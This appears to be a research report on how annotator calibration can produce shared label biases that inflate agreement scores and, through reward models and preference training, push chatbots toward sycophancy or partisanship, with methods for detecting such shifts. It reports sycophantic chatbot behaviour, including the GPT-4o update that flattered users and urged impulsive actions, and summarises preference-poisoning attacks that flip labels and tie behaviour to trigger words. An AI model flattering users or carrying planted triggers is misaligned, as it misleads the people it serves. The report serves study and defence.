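Mitchell recommended that researchers also report a reliability coefficient, which is the variance in true scores divided by the total variance. If true scores and errors each have a variance of 10, reliability is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.50. This measure has a similar weakness when researchers calculate it from the labels of two annotators with the same training, because the "true" scores then include anything both annotators consistently respond to. If training taught both of them to favor warmth, and this added 30 to the variance in true scores, reliability would rise to 40 ÷ 50, or 0.80, even if warmth had nothing to do with what the client wanted.

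### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Its main weakness is that people also agree by chance, especially when one label is very common. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio describe two people sorting remarks into statements and requests. If 95% of the remarks are statements and both people label at random in that proportion, they will agree on 90.5% of the remarks (0.95² + 0.05²), so an agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

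Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each of the two annotators uses each label.

Alpha is instead based on disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from everyone's pooled labels. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend alpha because it works with any number of annotators, missing labels, and ratings as well as categories.

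There are many other measures of agreement, and Hayes and Krippendorff mention a comparison of 43 for unordered categories alone. Switching between measures can change how chance or missing data affects the result, but they all use the same annotators' labels, so none can reveal a shift that all the annotators share.

### How a ruling raises the score

Suppose 80% of a project's pairs are clear, and each annotator labels these as the client intended 95% of the time. The other 20% are unclear cases in which one answer is more flattering. Each annotator's chance of choosing the flattering answer is 50% before the ruling and 90% after it. Annotators label separately throughout.

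Two annotators agree on a clear pair if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). On unclear pairs they agree half the time before the ruling and 82% of the time after it (0.9² + 0.1²). Overall agreement therefore rises from 82.4% (0.8 × 90.5% + 0.2 × 50%) to 88.8%.

Suppose the answers appear in random order, so annotators choose the left one about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa rises from (0.824 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.65, to about 0.78.

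| Measure | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on clear pairs | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Agreement on unclear pairs | 50% | 82% |
| Agreement on all pairs | 82.4% | 88.8% |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Labels as intended, if the client wants the flattering answer on unclear pairs | 86% | 94% |
| Labels as intended, if the client wants the blunt answer on unclear pairs | 86% | 78% |

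The top four rows are the same whatever the client wanted. If the client wanted blunt answers, the ruling raised the number of wrong labels from 1,400 to 2,200 in every 10,000.

The client might also have wanted the flattering answer on half the unclear pairs and the blunt one on the rest. The share of labels the client would accept then stays at 86%, but of the 1,000 wrong labels on unclear pairs, the number that are too flattering rises from 500 before the ruling to 900 afterwards.

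Many researchers who label language data treat a kappa above 0.8 as good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace this custom to a cautious remark by Krippendorff, who later called even 0.8 a low standard. The ruling raises the project's kappa from below 0.67 into the range for tentative conclusions. If 94% of annotators followed the ruling instead of 90%, kappa would just exceed 0.8, but a client that wanted blunt answers would be slightly worse off. A stricter threshold therefore gives the vendor more reason to enforce its rulings, including mistaken ones.

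### Agreement that the written rules do not explain

Agreement is more informative when annotators share only the written guidelines. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, requires annotators to work from the same written instructions "and only these", without talking to one another about the task. A calibration session can involve thorough but undocumented training, discussions about how to interpret the instructions, and settling doubts by consensus, each of which produces deceptively high agreement.

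Krippendorff distinguishes three things that a client might want to know:

- Stability is whether the same person gives the same label again later.
- Replicability is whether other people, working separately from the same instructions, give the same labels.
- Accuracy is whether the labels match a trusted standard.

A shared shift can leave the labels stable, because an annotator who remembers the ruling will apply it again next month. The labels would be harder to replicate if a lead gave the ruling only aloud, since new annotators with only the guidelines would not know about it. The vendor would miss this problem if it measured agreement only among people who attended the session. Once the ruling is in the guidelines, newcomers can replicate the labels, but the labels may still be inaccurate.

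Artstein and Poesio apply similar conditions to language data. They argue that adding rules during labelling, or letting annotators consult one another about problems the instructions did not foresee, makes the data useless for measuring replicability. A subtler problem is that long-term collaborators may agree because they know what the research is for, rather than because they follow the manual. An experienced annotation team might likewise agree because its members share an idea of the client's taste, whether or not that idea is correct.

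These warnings are about what a vendor can infer from its agreement figures. They don't mean it should stop calibrating annotators, because a client mainly needs usable labels, whether or not outsiders could reproduce them.

Annotators can also develop shared errors without meeting. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) considers people who classify the tone of congressional speeches on immigration. When the guidelines do not settle how to classify a speech, annotators use their own reasoning in good faith, which can break the assumption that their errors are independent. For example, two annotators who both treat statistics as a sign of a neutral tone would make the same mistakes on the same speeches.

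Harvey and colleagues list five sources of annotation problems: ambiguous instructions, simple error, data that contain too little information, subjectivity, and the wrong kind of annotators. Ambiguity often shows up as low agreement. A ruling gets annotators to agree even if the written rule is as ambiguous as before, so a manager who looks for low agreement will no longer find the unclear pairs.

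### More votes can strengthen the tilt

A majority vote removes many independent mistakes. If each of three annotators is wrong 20% of the time, at least two are wrong on 10.4% of pairs (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). But if each annotator has a 90% chance of choosing the flattering answer, the same formula shows that the majority will choose it 97.2% of the time.

| Chance for one annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
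|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of an independent error | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 50% chance of the flattering answer | 50% | 50% |
| 60% chance of the flattering answer | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 90% chance of the flattering answer | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Voting increases the share of labels that go to the answer most annotators already favour. Even the weak lean in the 60% row grows, so a small shift caused by wording or examples can become larger in the final data.

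In a project of 10,000 pairs for the client that wanted blunt answers, using three votes per pair cuts the errors on clear pairs from 400 to about 58 but raises the errors on unclear pairs from 1,800 to 1,944. The client pays for three times as many labels, and the share of pairs with a label it would accept rises from 78% to 80%.

Agreement between two annotators is stronger evidence that a label is right when they make their mistakes independently. If each is independently wrong on 20% of pairs, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. After the mistaken ruling, two annotators both choose the flattering answer on 81% of unclear pairs and the blunt answer, which is the correct one, on 1%, so when they agree on an unclear pair they are right about 1% of the time.

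Artstein and Poesio point out that an optimistic investment analyst and a pessimistic one rarely agree, but when both say "buy", their advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two like-minded analysts. They also recommend using more than two annotators, to make it less likely that everyone shares a deviant reading of the guidelines. Adding annotators helps only if they arrive at such readings independently.

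### Inferring the right label from agreement

More sophisticated methods give some annotators more weight than others. Dawid and Skene (1979) described the best-known of these methods in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They developed it for patient records, where observers might disagree and nobody knew the true answer. The method starts with a rough guess at the right labels, such as the majority's choice. It estimates each person's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle.

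The method can overrule a majority. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Because category 1 is rare and the third annotator is the most reliable, the method estimates only an 11% chance that category 1 is right.

However, Dawid and Skene's model assumes that once the true label is fixed, annotators make their mistakes independently. Under this assumption, if nearly everyone chooses the flattering answer, the best explanation is that it is correct. Suppose the model starts from even odds and uses an accuracy of 90% for each annotator. Each vote for the flattering answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by nine, so three votes make them 729 to 1.

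The estimated error rates will then be wrong as well. Suppose the client wanted blunt answers, and one annotator always chooses them on unclear pairs, giving the intended label on 96% of all pairs. A colleague who follows the ruling on 90% of unclear pairs gives the intended label on only 78% of all pairs. If the method picks the flattering answer for every unclear pair, it will estimate the first annotator's accuracy at 76% and the colleague's at 94%. A vendor that used these scores to decide whom to keep would dismiss the better annotator.

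Better analysis of the same labels cannot fully solve this. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that, for questions with two possible answers, the pattern of observed labels stays the same if every true label is reversed and the error rates are exchanged to match. If 90% of annotators choose flattery over bluntness, they could be 90% accurate because flattery is right, or 10% accurate because bluntness is right. Deciding between these explanations requires outside information, such as knowing that a particular annotator is right more often than not.

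Across the whole project, it is safe to assume that most annotators are usually right, because most pairs are clear. That assumption fails on the unclear pairs if the lead misread the client. Detecting the error takes a judgement that does not depend on the vendor's training, such as the client's own labels on a sample of those pairs or, for factual questions, an independent check of the facts. Gold tasks with a client-confirmed key can also detect it, but only if they include unclear cases. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees warned that unrepresentative gold labels will systematically miss problems.

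Newer methods account for errors that annotators share. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree* (2026) deals with AI systems that make the same mistakes because they share a base model or a prompt. A group of such systems can create a false majority, so the proposed method counts the group as roughly one vote. That should help if there are enough independent annotators outside the group. But when one vendor has trained the whole workforce, the group may include every annotator, and its single vote still decides the label.

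Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study how to decide whether to buy another check of a label. In their example, an annotator prefers the longer of two answers although the other is better, and two reviewers with the same taste approve the label. They prove that a method that treats such approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their method allows for two explanations, that the label is correct or that it reflects a shared bias. When another approval would fit both equally well, the method can instead request a fresh label or refer the pair for a final decision.

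In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this method reduced the expected cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. It requires a description of how each possible bias affects people's judgements. A client could try to describe the effect of a familiar bias, such as a preference for long answers, but would struggle to describe the effect of a ruling it has never heard of.

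### Why patterned errors do more harm than noise

Training a model on many labels tends to average out random mistakes. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with a simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of them. They tested it on the remaining 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

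When the mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, even at very low kappas. It had learned the real relationship, and some of its apparent errors were errors in the test labels. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower kappas its measured performance was higher than its real performance. The kappa at which this inflation began depended on how strongly the items' features predicted the correct label. It began below about 0.55 if they predicted the label very strongly, but could begin above 0.8 if they predicted it only weakly.

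The earlier example shows the same reversal if the client wanted blunt answers on unclear pairs and the model learns everything predictable in the labels. Before the ruling, the model gets the clear pairs right and can only guess on the unclear ones, so it matches 86% of fresh labels from the same annotators and 90% of the client's intended judgements. After the ruling, it matches 94% of the annotators' labels but only 80% of the intended judgements. A client that tested the model on labels from the same vendor would think it had improved.

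Reidsma and Carletta advise looking for patterns in the disagreements. If annotators disagree at random, their labels on the disputed items should be unrelated to each other, so any correlation is a warning. This check could expose a single annotator who habitually rewards flattery, but it would probably miss a ruling that everyone follows, because most of the affected pairs would no longer be in dispute. Their simulation used one feature and five categories, which is simpler than preference labelling, but the problem applies widely because a learning algorithm cannot distinguish a pattern the client wanted from one the trainers introduced.

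### When low agreement is worse

A vendor could fairly reply that inconsistent labels are useless. Mitchell accepted that reliability limits how useful a measure can be, and Artstein and Poesio treat acceptable agreement as a minimum requirement. If annotators disagree, either some of them are wrong or the guidelines do not suit the data.

This reply is strongest for clear pairs. If tired or poorly trained annotators choose the intended answer only 60% of the time, the client would need about 65 independent votes on each pair for the majority to be right 95% of the time. One careful annotator can be right that often alone. So training that makes careless annotators careful is very valuable, and rising agreement on clear pairs is good evidence that it has worked.

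Low agreement is also worse when annotators are evenly split on an unclear pair but the client has a preference. More votes cannot help if each annotator is equally likely to choose either answer, and more training data would only teach the model that both answers are equally good. A ruling from a lead who knows the client well will usually help.

Disagreement among annotators is a smaller problem than a shared bias when uncoached annotators already lean the way the client wants and the client can afford many labels. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 crowdworkers' labels for each use of an ambiguous word. They used Dawid and Skene's method to get confident answers for most of these uses, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, at less than half the cost. That confidence depends on the crowdworkers making independent mistakes, which is more plausible for people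 who have never met than for a team that has just left a calibration session.

Clients can also use disagreement to find where to look for problems. Before the ruling, agreement was 50% on unclear pairs and 90.5% on clear ones, a gap that anyone with the data could notice. Afterwards, agreement was 82% on unclear pairs and still 90.5% on clear ones, so the unclear pairs could be mistaken for ordinary ones that are slightly harder.

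## How does a shared tilt in the labels turn into flattery or partisanship in a model?

A tilt in the labels can grow or shrink when the client fits the reward model, and again when it trains the chatbot on that model's scores. In the example of the mistaken ruling, the tilt might still matter even though only a fifth of the pairs were unclear. A simple calculation shows why, although experiments suggest that it overstates the effect.

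### A worked example

The Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between two answers' rewards into a chance of winning:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

The gap is A's reward minus B's, and e is about 2.718. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that A is preferred, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Fitting a reward model means finding the rewards that make the observed labels as likely as possible.

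Suppose the reward model can detect only whether an answer flatters the user, and every pair contains one answer that does and one that doesn't. The flattering answer wins 50% of clear pairs and 97.2% of unclear pairs, the same rate as when three annotators voted after the mistaken ruling. It therefore wins 59.4% of all pairs (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 97.2%). To match that rate, the reward model scores flattering answers about 0.38 points higher than the others, which is ln(0.594 ÷ 0.406).

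Training the chatbot can magnify this seemingly minor tilt. Developers reward the chatbot for high scores and penalise it for moving far from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this step using an idealised optimum, in which the old probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(reward ÷ penalty strength), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. With an illustrative penalty strength of 0.1, an extra 0.38 points of reward multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 46, so a chatbot that flattered users half the time would end up doing so about 98% of the time. A weaker penalty would let the chatbot move further.

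| Unclear pairs won by the flattering answer | All pairs won by it | Reward for flattery | Flattering answers after training, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 0.08 | 69% |
| 75% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 90% | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |
| 97.2% | 59.4% | 0.38 | 98% |

The result depends heavily on how hard the developer optimises. With a setting of 1 instead of 0.1, the chatbot in the last row would flatter users 59.4% of the time, matching the labels. The starting point matters too. With the original setting, a model that started out flattering users 10% of the time would reach 84%, and one that started at 1% would reach 32%.

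### What the example leaves out

Real reward models respond to many features, and most of them matter more than flattery. With three votes per pair, the intended answer wins more than 99% of the clear pairs, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 4.9. If the reward model can detect what makes those answers better, a correct but blunt answer will still easily beat a flattering wrong one. The extra 0.38 points for flattery would mostly matter when two answers are otherwise about equally good.

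Developers also train for a limited time and may stop when other qualities start to decline, so a chatbot may not get near the idealised optimum.

A reward model may be able to tell the two kinds of pair apart, although the example assumes it can't. It could then learn to reward flattery only on prompts like those the ruling covered. The gap would be about 3.5 on those prompts, instead of 0.38, and zero on all others. The clear pairs would limit where the tilt appeared but wouldn't weaken it there. After training, the chatbot might nearly always flatter founders who sounded committed to their plans but treat everyone else as before.

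### Does preference training make models more sycophantic?

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed human comparisons collected by Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, according to the summary of their work in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

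Shapira and colleagues worked out that training increases agreement with a user's false belief if, among the answers the starting model might give, those that agree tend to earn higher rewards. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake, can create this difference in reward.

The strength of people's preferences matters, as does the number of pairs that lean each way. Suppose that, for one prompt, annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine mixed pairs but only 1% of the time on a tenth. The average of ln(chance ÷ (1 − chance)) is then slightly negative, so light training would make agreement less common even though annotators favoured it on nine of the ten pairs. A ruling that produces near-unanimous labels can also have much more influence than a mild preference across the same number of pairs.

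The researchers also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the chatbot wrote more answers per question, agreement became more common among the chosen answers to those questions and less common on the rest. Optimising for reward can therefore also reduce sycophancy, as it did on most of these questions.

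Later measurements showed only a modest preference for agreement in human labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how far each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user. It also looked separately at cases where the user's claim was invalid, because agreeing with a valid claim isn't sycophantic.

| Dataset | Who judged | More agreeable answer preferred | Less agreeable answer preferred | Margin for agreement on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
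|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. The margins suggest that who judges and in what role can affect whether labels reward bad agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts favour agreement more, partly because they may share the mistake in the prompt. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this idea, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the judges or their instructions.

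When one answer was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, almost the same as the 59.4% in the worked example. If that example were realistic, training on ordinary preference data should make models flatter users nearly all the time.

The best measurements of individual training stages show much smaller changes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learn from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training, which comes later.

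Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase was in how often Tülu 3 echoed opinions, which rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. The score fell in other comparisons, and the average change across all nine was close to zero.

This is good evidence against blaming preference labels for most sycophancy, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence about a shared shift, because the study did not compare labels produced under different rulings. Yang and colleagues also found that preferred answers were, on average, more sycophantic than rejected ones by an internal measure in all three families, so the labels did favor sycophancy to some degree. Stronger models had also written much of the fine-tuning data, and they may have passed on habits from their own preference training.

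A vendor's reading can also reach the chatbot through example answers. If annotators have learned to respect a founder's confidence, the answers they write will probably be encouraging. A chatbot trained on those answers would start preference training with a stronger tendency to flatter, and a reward for flattery would have more to amplify.

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how they measure sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* points out that a model can change its answer either because the user's claim strongly influenced it or because it held the original answer only weakly. The paper argues that later training mostly changes how firmly a model holds its answers. A benchmark that counts changed answers would not distinguish between the two causes.

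### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a sycophantic chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. As far as OpenAI's account shows, annotator training had nothing to do with it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief mistake could affect a great many conversations.

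OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This supports one part of the worked example and one of the objections to it. A modest reward for pleasing people can noticeably change a chatbot, but other rewards can suppress the effect for a long time. A tilt in a vendor's labels might therefore do little until the client reduces the weight of the rewards that were suppressing it. The client would then probably suspect its latest update rather than labels it had bought months earlier.

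OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in small trials liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. A client that trains a model on labels with a shared shift could make the same mistake if users enjoy the flattery as much as the annotators' ruling implied they should.

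### Political preferences in reward models

It may take fewer tilted labels to make a model partisan than to make it flatter users. Almost any answer can flatter the user, so pairs where one answer is clearly better provide plenty of evidence that flattery doesn't generally improve an answer. Partisanship mostly arises in political conversations, where there may be few such pairs.

Suppose 300 of a project's 10,000 pairs are political, and 200 of those are unclear. After a ruling, the answer that favours one party wins 90% of the unclear pairs and half of the other 100. It therefore wins 230 of the 300 pairs, or 77%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.2. That is three times the gap for flattery, even though the ruling covered a tenth as many unclear pairs. But a reward model would learn this preference less reliably from so few examples, and its existing preferences would matter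 more.

Researchers have found political preferences in reward models without any sign that a vendor taught them. An early study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), compared the rewards for left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Every open reward model it tested favoured left-leaning statements. The study then trained reward models on datasets about truthfulness, after removing explicitly political content, and 11 of 12 still favoured left-leaning statements. Labels unrelated to politics can evidently leave a political lean in place, or perhaps create one.

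In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score each possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned each model's scores into a distribution of opinions and compared it with how different groups of people had answered. The models varied a lot in how closely they matched the public overall, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was fairly consistent across models. For political parties, the average rank correlation between models was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order.

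The groups that matched best included people from the American South, people with less formal education, and those who named their party as "Other". People with more extreme political views matched worse. This pattern doesn't look like a simple preference for the left. The method may explain part of the difference, because a reward model that scores every survey answer about the same will appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's views did not overcome the differences.

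Some of these preferences come from the language model that the reward model is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models in the same way on the same preference pairs, but started from two different language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They then used the reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The language models already differed in this way before they were trained on preferences.

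More labels reduced the difference but did not reliably remove it. The Llama and Gemma reward models needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to become similar, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. The smallest dataset in these experiments had 13,000 pairs, so a project with 10,000 would probably leave much of the original difference.

The finding concerns freedom and love, not party politics, but it makes a political lean harder to trace to its source. A client whose reward model favours the left cannot infer that its vendor taught annotators to favour the left. Conversely, if the language model leans left and the labels lean right, the reward model may look balanced, and the client might notice the tilt in the labels only after using them with a different language model.

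### What poisoning experiments show about dose

Security researchers have studied how many bad labels it takes to change a model through a poisoning attack, in which somebody deliberately corrupts the training data, for example by marking the worse answer as better. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) summarises two such studies of preference data.

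In RankPoison, an attack that Wang and colleagues described in 2024, a malicious annotator flips selected labels so that the chatbot learns to write longer answers. The attack can also tie the longer answers to a trigger word, and the chatbot otherwise behaves much as before. PoisonBench, a 2024 set of tests by Fu and colleagues, found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the effect on the model. Abbas and colleagues take this to mean that a small increase in the share can cause a disproportionately large change in behaviour.

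A later paper, *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025), analyses the minimum number of flips and shows that an attacker can often get the same reward model with fewer flips than existing methods use. A reward model represents each pair with a limited number of features, so many different sets of labels can produce the same model, and the attacker can look for the set that needs the fewest flips. The reduction is largest when the dataset has many more pairs than the reward model has features, as it often does in practice.

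Yang, Xu and Lai studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). In their simplified version, each flipped label adds a fixed push to the training, in a direction that depends on how the two answers differ. Doubling the total push an attacker needs also doubles the minimum number of flips. The actual number may be higher, because the available pairs may not push in the right directions.

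These results suggest that a small share of labels can matter, but they can't be used to predict the effect of a vendor's ruling. An attacker chooses the labels that will have the most effect, while a ruling changes the labels on whichever unclear pairs happen to be in the project. Each changed label should therefore have less effect, on average, than in an attack.

A shared shift can make up for this by changing more labels. In the 10,000-pair project, the flattering answer would have won about 1,000 of the 2,000 unclear pairs without the ruling. With the ruling and majority votes, it wins 1,944. The net change of 944 labels is 9.4% of the dataset, and their effects add up because they all reward flattery. An attacker who flips a few labels also leaves many similar pairs with honest labels that contradict the flipped ones, whereas a ruling leaves few such contradictions. The ruling may even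 have a natural trigger, such as a user who sounds committed.

The closest experiment to a shared shift concerned gender stereotypes. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had models recommend one of two jobs to people who differed only in apparent gender. The researchers flipped each label that went against the stereotype with the same probability, rather than selecting the most effective ones to flip. As they raised this probability, chatbots trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotypical recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the altered labels concerned only jobs. A ruling about business plans might similarly affect how a chatbot responds to a user's novel or diet, though nobody appears to have tested this.

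### How rubrics and AI graders carry a ruling further

A vendor's ruling can keep affecting training after the vendor's annotators have moved on to other projects. If the client or vendor adds a ruling such as "respects the user's confidence" to a rubric, an AI grader can apply it to every answer a chatbot writes during training, including answers to prompts the annotators never saw.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how the wording of rubrics affects sycophancy. They chose 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to encourage agreement. For each value, they asked an AI model to write one rubric that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. Although their request didn't mention sycophancy, the supportiveness rubric penalised answers that challenged the user's position, and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious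 corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers used each rubric to train a copy of a small Llama model. Each copy wrote several answers to each prompt, a grader scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The researchers then measured how often each copy agreed with users when it should have challenged them.

| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement under rubrics that emphasised the value |
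|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 percentage points |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

After 1,000 steps, the rate was 39.9% with the emphasised values and 36.9% with their opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The gap was still growing when training ended.

The effect is modest, even though the researchers picked the values most likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. A model trained with a neutral grader had a rate of 37.9%, so emphasising a value raised the rate by only about 2 points. A vendor's ruling could have a larger effect if it directly required graders to prefer encouragement, but these results make a jump like the one in the worked example look unlikely over a short training run.

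Training for warmth seems to carry a similar risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A ruling only about tone could therefore affect whether the chatbot tells users they are wrong.

An AI grader can also end up applying a ruling that nobody wrote into its rubric. Developers adjust a grader's instructions or examples until its grades agree well enough with human labels. If those labels follow a vendor's ruling, a grader that applies the ruling will look more accurate than one that doesn't, so the developer may keep it and use it on far more answers than the annotators labelled.

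Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their grader on 299 examples. Three of the authors had labelled these, discussing conflicting cases before finalising the labels. The grader matched the majority label on 92% of the examples, but matching any reading the three had settled on together would have counted towards that figure.

Rubrics can also make a tilt easier to control. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's principles for Claude into a rubric of 329 items, each scored separately. They used 89 of the items in their experiments and calculated an answer's reward as a weighted sum of its scores. When they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones, all three models they trained gave more conservative answers, including on political topics that were not in the training data. A vendor or developer could use the same method to create or correct a political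 tilt.

The rubric-based reward models also passed on much less of the gender bias in the altered labels. Their rubric had an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none that could express a preference for giving men or women particular jobs, so the models had few ways to learn the stereotype from the labels. This protection works only if the rubric has no item for the unwanted preference. If the vendor's ruling is one of the items, the reward model can learn it directly.

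A clearly named rubric item is easier for the client to check. When Gaebler and colleagues estimated the weights from one model's judgements, sycophancy received a positive weight, although Anthropic's principles discourage it. They saw the mistake and replaced the reward with a penalty, which made the trained chatbot much less sensitive to whether users said they liked a piece of work. A positive weight on "respects the user's confidence" could have much the same effect as one on sycophancy, but a client reading the rubric would have less reason to question it.

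## How can a client detect a shared shift in interpretation?

The client needs something to compare the vendor's labels with, because it cannot detect a shared shift from those labels alone. It must first decide how it wants the contested cases labelled.

### Stating the intended reading

The client could begin with about 200 contested pairs, preferably from labels made before the first calibration session, when annotators still disagree about them. Several of the client's staff then separately mark each pair A, B or "either is fine", without seeing the vendor's labels.

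If nearly all of them choose the list of flaws for overconfident founders, the client can use that choice as a reference. If they split evenly, the client has not yet decided which reading it intends.

Coyne lists agreement with the designers' own "gold" labels as one way to validate annotations. This suits projects that follow the extension model. A client that wants to learn what the public thinks should instead compare the annotations with labels from a fresh sample of the public.

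A client can miss a shared shift in interpretation if it checks only whether the vendor's labels rank AI models in the expected order. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared labels from experts and crowdworkers, who often disagreed on individual items, yet both sets of labels ranked a small number of models identically. Those disagreements matter because a reward model learns from individual labels. Using an AI judge as the reference is also unreliable, because the judge may agree more with one group than the other. In the same study, three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

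### Relabelling by a second group

The most direct test is to have a second group label a random sample of the vendor's pairs after reading only the written guidelines. This group attends no calibration sessions, sees no clarification log and never talks to the vendor's staff. Its members should otherwise resemble the vendor's annotators, or differences in background could explain any disagreement between the two groups' labels.

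If the vendor's annotators choose the flattering answer on 90% of unclear pairs and the second group chooses it on 50%, the client knows that the guidelines don't determine which answer is right for these pairs and that the vendor's training taught its annotators which one to choose. The client still has to check its own staff's labels to learn whether that choice was correct.

This test can't detect bias in the guidelines themselves, because both groups read them. If a ruling was added in version 1.1, the second group will follow it too, so the client should give them version 1.0. Recruiting a second group is also expensive. It is cheaper to split the vendor's new recruits at random and have half label the sample before they learn about any rulings.

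### How many labels the client needs

The sample must be large enough to distinguish a shift from luck. Researchers often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. If the two groups choose the flattering answer with probabilities p and q, the client needs approximately:

labels per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

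| Flattering answers in the two groups | Labels needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 52% and 50% | about 9,800 |
| 59.4% and 50% | about 440 |
| 70% and 50% | about 90 |
| 90% and 50% | about 20 |

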